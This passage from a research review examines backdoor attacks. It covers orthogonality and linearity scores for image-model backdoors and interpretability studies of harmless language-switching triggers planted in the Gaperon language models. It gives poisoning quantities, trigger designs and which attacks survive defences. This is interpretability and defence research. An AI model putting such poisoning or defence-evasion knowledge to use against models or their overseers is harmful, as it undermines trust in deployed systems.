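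Universal perturbations, which make a trained network misclassify many images but not necessarily into the same class, didn't cause this smoothing on either dataset.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured more directly how much a backdoor and the ordinary task interfere with each other. For orthogonality, they took a batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones, and averaged the gradient over each. The score is the angle between the two averages:

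angle = arccos((g_b · g_c) ÷ (|g_b| × |g_c|))

Here g_b is the average gradient for triggered images and g_c is the average gradient for clean images. When the angle between them is 90°, a small change to the weights that helps one task does not affect the other, while at 0° it helps both. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70° as orthogonal in practice.

To measure linearity, they ranked the neurons in each layer by their contribution to the response to triggered images and kept the top 3%. They added random noise to these neurons' inputs and fitted a linear regression to predict the change in output from the change in input. The score is R², the share of the variation in output that the regression explains, so 1 means a perfectly linear response.

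The table gives both scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the data. The last column shows how much of each attack survived NAD, a defence that retrains the network guided by a second, "teacher" network. TrojanNN and Dynamic use patches, LIRA uses faint noise generated by another network, and Instagram applies a photo filter. Composite is triggered by a combination of ordinary image content. The paper's name for SSBA is Invisible.

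| Attack | Orthogonality (angle) | Linearity (R²) | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| TrojanNN | 75.2° | 1.00 | 8.6% |
| Dynamic | 73.8° | 0.99 | 1.7% |
| LIRA | 72.8° | 1.00 | 100% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 2.2% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 96.5% |
| Input-aware | 70.7° | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| SSBA | 70.0° | 1.00 | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.3% |
| DFST | 64.5° | 0.79 | 4.5% |
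| Instagram | 62.4° | 0.82 | 2.1% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 93.9% |
| *No attack* | *42.3°* | *0.47* | |

Zhang and colleagues argue that defences of this kind work best against highly orthogonal backdoors, because the neurons that carry the backdoor are easier to separate from the rest. Reflection and Composite fit this pattern. But LIRA and SIG also survived NAD despite angles above 72°, while WaNet, DFST and Instagram did not survive it despite angles below 66°, so the angle is a poor guide to how well this defence works. The paper also states that the six attacks with linearity below 0.9 all have angles below 65°, which is wrong for SIG and, narrowly, for WaNet.

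Composite is the best evidence for reuse in image networks. Its trigger consists of things the network already recognises, and its angle is almost the same as the clean network's. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues made a patch work on only one class of image, the angle fell from about 79° to between 47° and 50°. A network has to use the features that identify a cat to learn a rule such as "a cat with a patch", but it can learn "anything with a patch" more or less independently. How separate a backdoor is therefore seems to depend partly on the rule the attacker chooses.

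Neither score explains why some attacks fail, since all 13 attacks in the table had an ASR of at least 94% before any defence. The angle can also change without affecting success. When the researchers trained the network to be less confident in the attacker's label, the patch's angle fell from 79° to 66° but ASR stayed at 100%.

They do offer a theory of why a backdoor persists. A network tends to learn the trigger first and the ordinary task later, so they treat the two as successive stages of training. If θ_b is the list of weights after the first stage and θ_c the list after the second, the lazy-training approximation gives the output for a triggered image x as

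f(x; θ_c) = f(x; θ_b) + ∇f(x; θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

If learning the ordinary task moves the weights at right angles to ∇f, the last term is zero and the backdoor does not change. In a test of this, a network trained for 10 passes on data poisoned with BadNets and then for 100 on clean data alone still had an attack success rate of 100%.

Wu and colleagues, however, almost removed a BadNets backdoor by fine-tuning on a much smaller set of clean images. The learning rate or other settings may explain the difference. The theory also requires a 90° angle between the two gradients. At 79°, about a fifth of a step along one gradient still points along the other (cos 79° ≈ 0.19), and this interference can add up over thousands of updates.

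### Backdoors that switch language

The angle is computed over all the weights at once, so it can't show which parts of a network respond to the trigger. To test whether a backdoor reuses ordinary parts, researchers need a behaviour that the model also produces without the trigger. Switching language is a good choice, and Souly and colleagues used it too.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted two harmless backdoors for research. One phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples, spread through pretraining so that the model saw each one once. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest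 model and at least 98% in the other two.

Three studies in 2026, by overlapping groups at the French research institute Inria, examined these models' internal computations. A transformer language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

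### Heads that carry both the trigger and ordinary language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (February 2026) used activation patching in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to find the heads that matter for the backdoor. This method copies a component's output from one run of a model into another and measures the effect. They first ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and saved each head's average output. They then ran it with a fake trigger of three other Latin words, replaced one head's output with the saved average, and measured the change in the log probability of the first token of the French text. If the probability rose from 1% to 4%, for example, the effect would be ln 4, or about 1.4. A large effect means the head carries information about whether the real trigger is present.

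They did the same without any trigger, comparing passages in French with the same passages in English. This identified the heads that carry ordinary information about language. For each model and language, they took the ten heads with the largest effects in each test and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, meaning three to six of the ten heads matched. In the 8-billion-weight model, five matched for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 of a head on average. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads probably handle language in general. In most cases, the head with the greatest overlap also gave similar outputs for the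 trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

This is good evidence of reuse, but in every comparison at least four of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. The cut-off of ten is also somewhat arbitrary, and the index doesn't reflect how large each head's effect is.

When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Predictions of French barely changed in the two larger models, even though the heads carry information about French. The researchers think these models have several ways to produce French because they trained on so much of it. If so, the French backdoor can use the shared heads but doesn't depend on them.

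By patching whole layers, Lasnier and colleagues found that the model had detected the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, while the heads that mattered most were generally in the upper layers.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in May. They measured the difference D between the average scores of a set of French tokens and a set of English ones, then calculated how much of the trigger's effect each patch restored:

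recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) ÷ (D_clean − D_corrupt)

In this formula, "clean" means with the trigger intact and "corrupt" means with noise in its place. The median D was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a patch that raised D to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

The model first gathers information from the trigger's nine tokens into the vector for the last token. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to about ten attention heads in four early layers. No single head had a recovery above about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for only 20% to 25%. Many other heads may therefore also contribute.

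The model learned a looser rule than the one in its training data. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time when its three Latin words were reordered, except when the order was fully reversed, which lowered the success rate to 69.8%. Scrambling the tokens within and between words mostly stopped the trigger from working. The early attention heads seem to combine the tokens of each word and then detect whether all three words are present, largely regardless of their order.

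The researchers followed the signal through the middle layers with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using the model's internal numbers. The probes identified ordinary French text correctly in every layer. They mostly classified triggered prompts as English in the middle and later layers, then as French at the end. Yet the signal was present throughout. Replacing the numbers for the last trigger token removed about 95% of the effect at each of three layers, even when the researchers used ordinary words instead of noise for the replacement.

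Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that separates French from English, but their own check makes this doubtful. They calculated the French-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in the first six layers. They acknowledge that in the layers where the probes miss the signal, there is no stable French-English direction for it to be orthogonal to.

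The probes may also have learned to recognise the language the model has been reading instead of the one it is about to write, because they were trained on complete French and English sentences. A triggered prompt is in English apart from the Latin words, so "English" would then be the correct label. A useful comparison would be to run the probes on an English prompt that asks for a French translation. If they miss the coming switch there too, the hidden signal may be the model's normal way of preparing to change language.

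The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect. The attention heads in layer 17 add roughly another 22%, though their share varied a lot between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues had also found a head in layer 17 that mattered for both triggers.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

A component can respond to the trigger without doing anything to change the language. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested for this in September with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

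x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how active that feature is. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any one token. A researcher can see which features become active after the trigger, remove a feature by setting hⱼ to zero, or add its direction to the model's activations on a prompt without the trigger.

Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of general text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, from autoencoders whose training text contained about 1% triggered examples. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

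| Trigger | Where the features came from | F1 | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

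All three places contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only features from the residual stream had much control over the output. A defender who removed the feature that best detected the trigger could easily leave the backdoor working. Removing features stopped the German backdoor completely, but adding them never produced German here. Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding them failed because less than 1% of the training text was German.

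The residual-stream results need some caution because the successful autoencoders aimed for only about one active feature per token, so removing that feature takes away most of what the autoencoder has kept about the token. The model still wrote English 89% of the time after the French features were removed, so it hadn't simply broken. But when the autoencoders aimed for five active features, inserting them stopped most or all of the triggered switching before the researchers removed any features.

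One result suggests that recognising a trigger and choosing a language are partly separate steps. In several of the layer-15 autoencoders, the best detector for the French trigger was also the best detector for the German one, so something else presumably determines the output language. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare had at least one strong detector shared by both triggers. The smallest model had no shared strong detector in 10 layers.

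Features near the end of the model mostly reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. The best French feature in the last layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on a lot of other text. Removing the selected features from that layer didn't reduce the switching to French at all.

### How much of the backdoor is new

The "reuse" and "separate path" accounts are partly compatible, because they can describe different stages of the same process. The three Latin words had no special meaning before the poisoning, so the model had to learn something new to recognise them, but it could already write French. The simplest reading of the three studies is that a newly learned detector sends a signal through the residual stream to parts of the model that also handle ordinary language. Even the detector may be only partly new, since language models routinely assemble tokens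 into words.

The middle of the signal's path through the model is less clear. Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads in layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-weight model, while the probes of Kulumba and colleagues did worst from layer 17 to layer 26. These results are compatible if the signal takes a separate form at first and reaches the shared language heads later.

To show that the backdoor uses the ordinary controls for language, researchers would have to find those controls without using the trigger, then test whether disabling them stops the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues came close by training autoencoders on text without triggers and finding features that could switch up to 91% of clean prompts to French and 93% to German. But inserting these autoencoders into the model cut triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, so they couldn't test how removing the features would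 affect the backdoor.

This picture fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a trigger is one more feature of the training data. It also fits part of Seddik and Seddik's theory, in which a feature that detects the trigger adds to an existing score. We can infer less from it about capacity, because nobody has measured how much of a network a new detector uses.

The gap between the French and German triggers was at most 1.6 percentage points at any size, even though the models had seen very little German. If reuse made attacks easier, the French trigger should have worked much better. The German in the poisoned samples may have been enough to make up for the difference in exposure, or 25,600 samples may be so many that any difference disappears. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is also hard to explain by reuse, since 250 documents were enough to teach it although ordinary text gives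 a model little reason to write gibberish.

A backdoor that produces harmful output may also work differently from one that changes the output language. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, so such a backdoor may have to suppress the refusal as well as recognise the trigger. The Gaperon studies can't show whether it would do this by reusing the model's existing mechanisms.

### Why failed implants would help

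All three studies examined backdoors that worked, so it is hard to say what separates them from backdoors that fail. Antoun and colleagues did find a failure, but in a different model family. In early tests on Apertus, a set of open multilingual models whose pretraining data included a trigger for answering in German, the trigger didn't work reliably. They think this is probably because the data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. Each Gaperon trigger had 256 times as many exposures. They also couldn't get the autoencoders to train reliably on the largest Gaperon model, whose triggers work about 99% of the time.

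The researchers didn't report what happens inside Apertus when it processes the trigger. The model may not detect the phrase, or it may detect it without connecting it to German. The second possibility is worth testing because Gaperon had perfect detectors that had no control over its output. If this is common, poisoned samples would have to teach a model both to detect the trigger and to connect it to the intended output, and the number needed for each could differ.

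Gaperon could provide a better comparison, because its developers planned to release hundreds of copies of the models saved during training. The poisoned samples were spread through pretraining, so the triggers probably don't work yet in the earliest copies. Applying activation patching to successive copies would show whether the detector forms before the language switch or at the same time.
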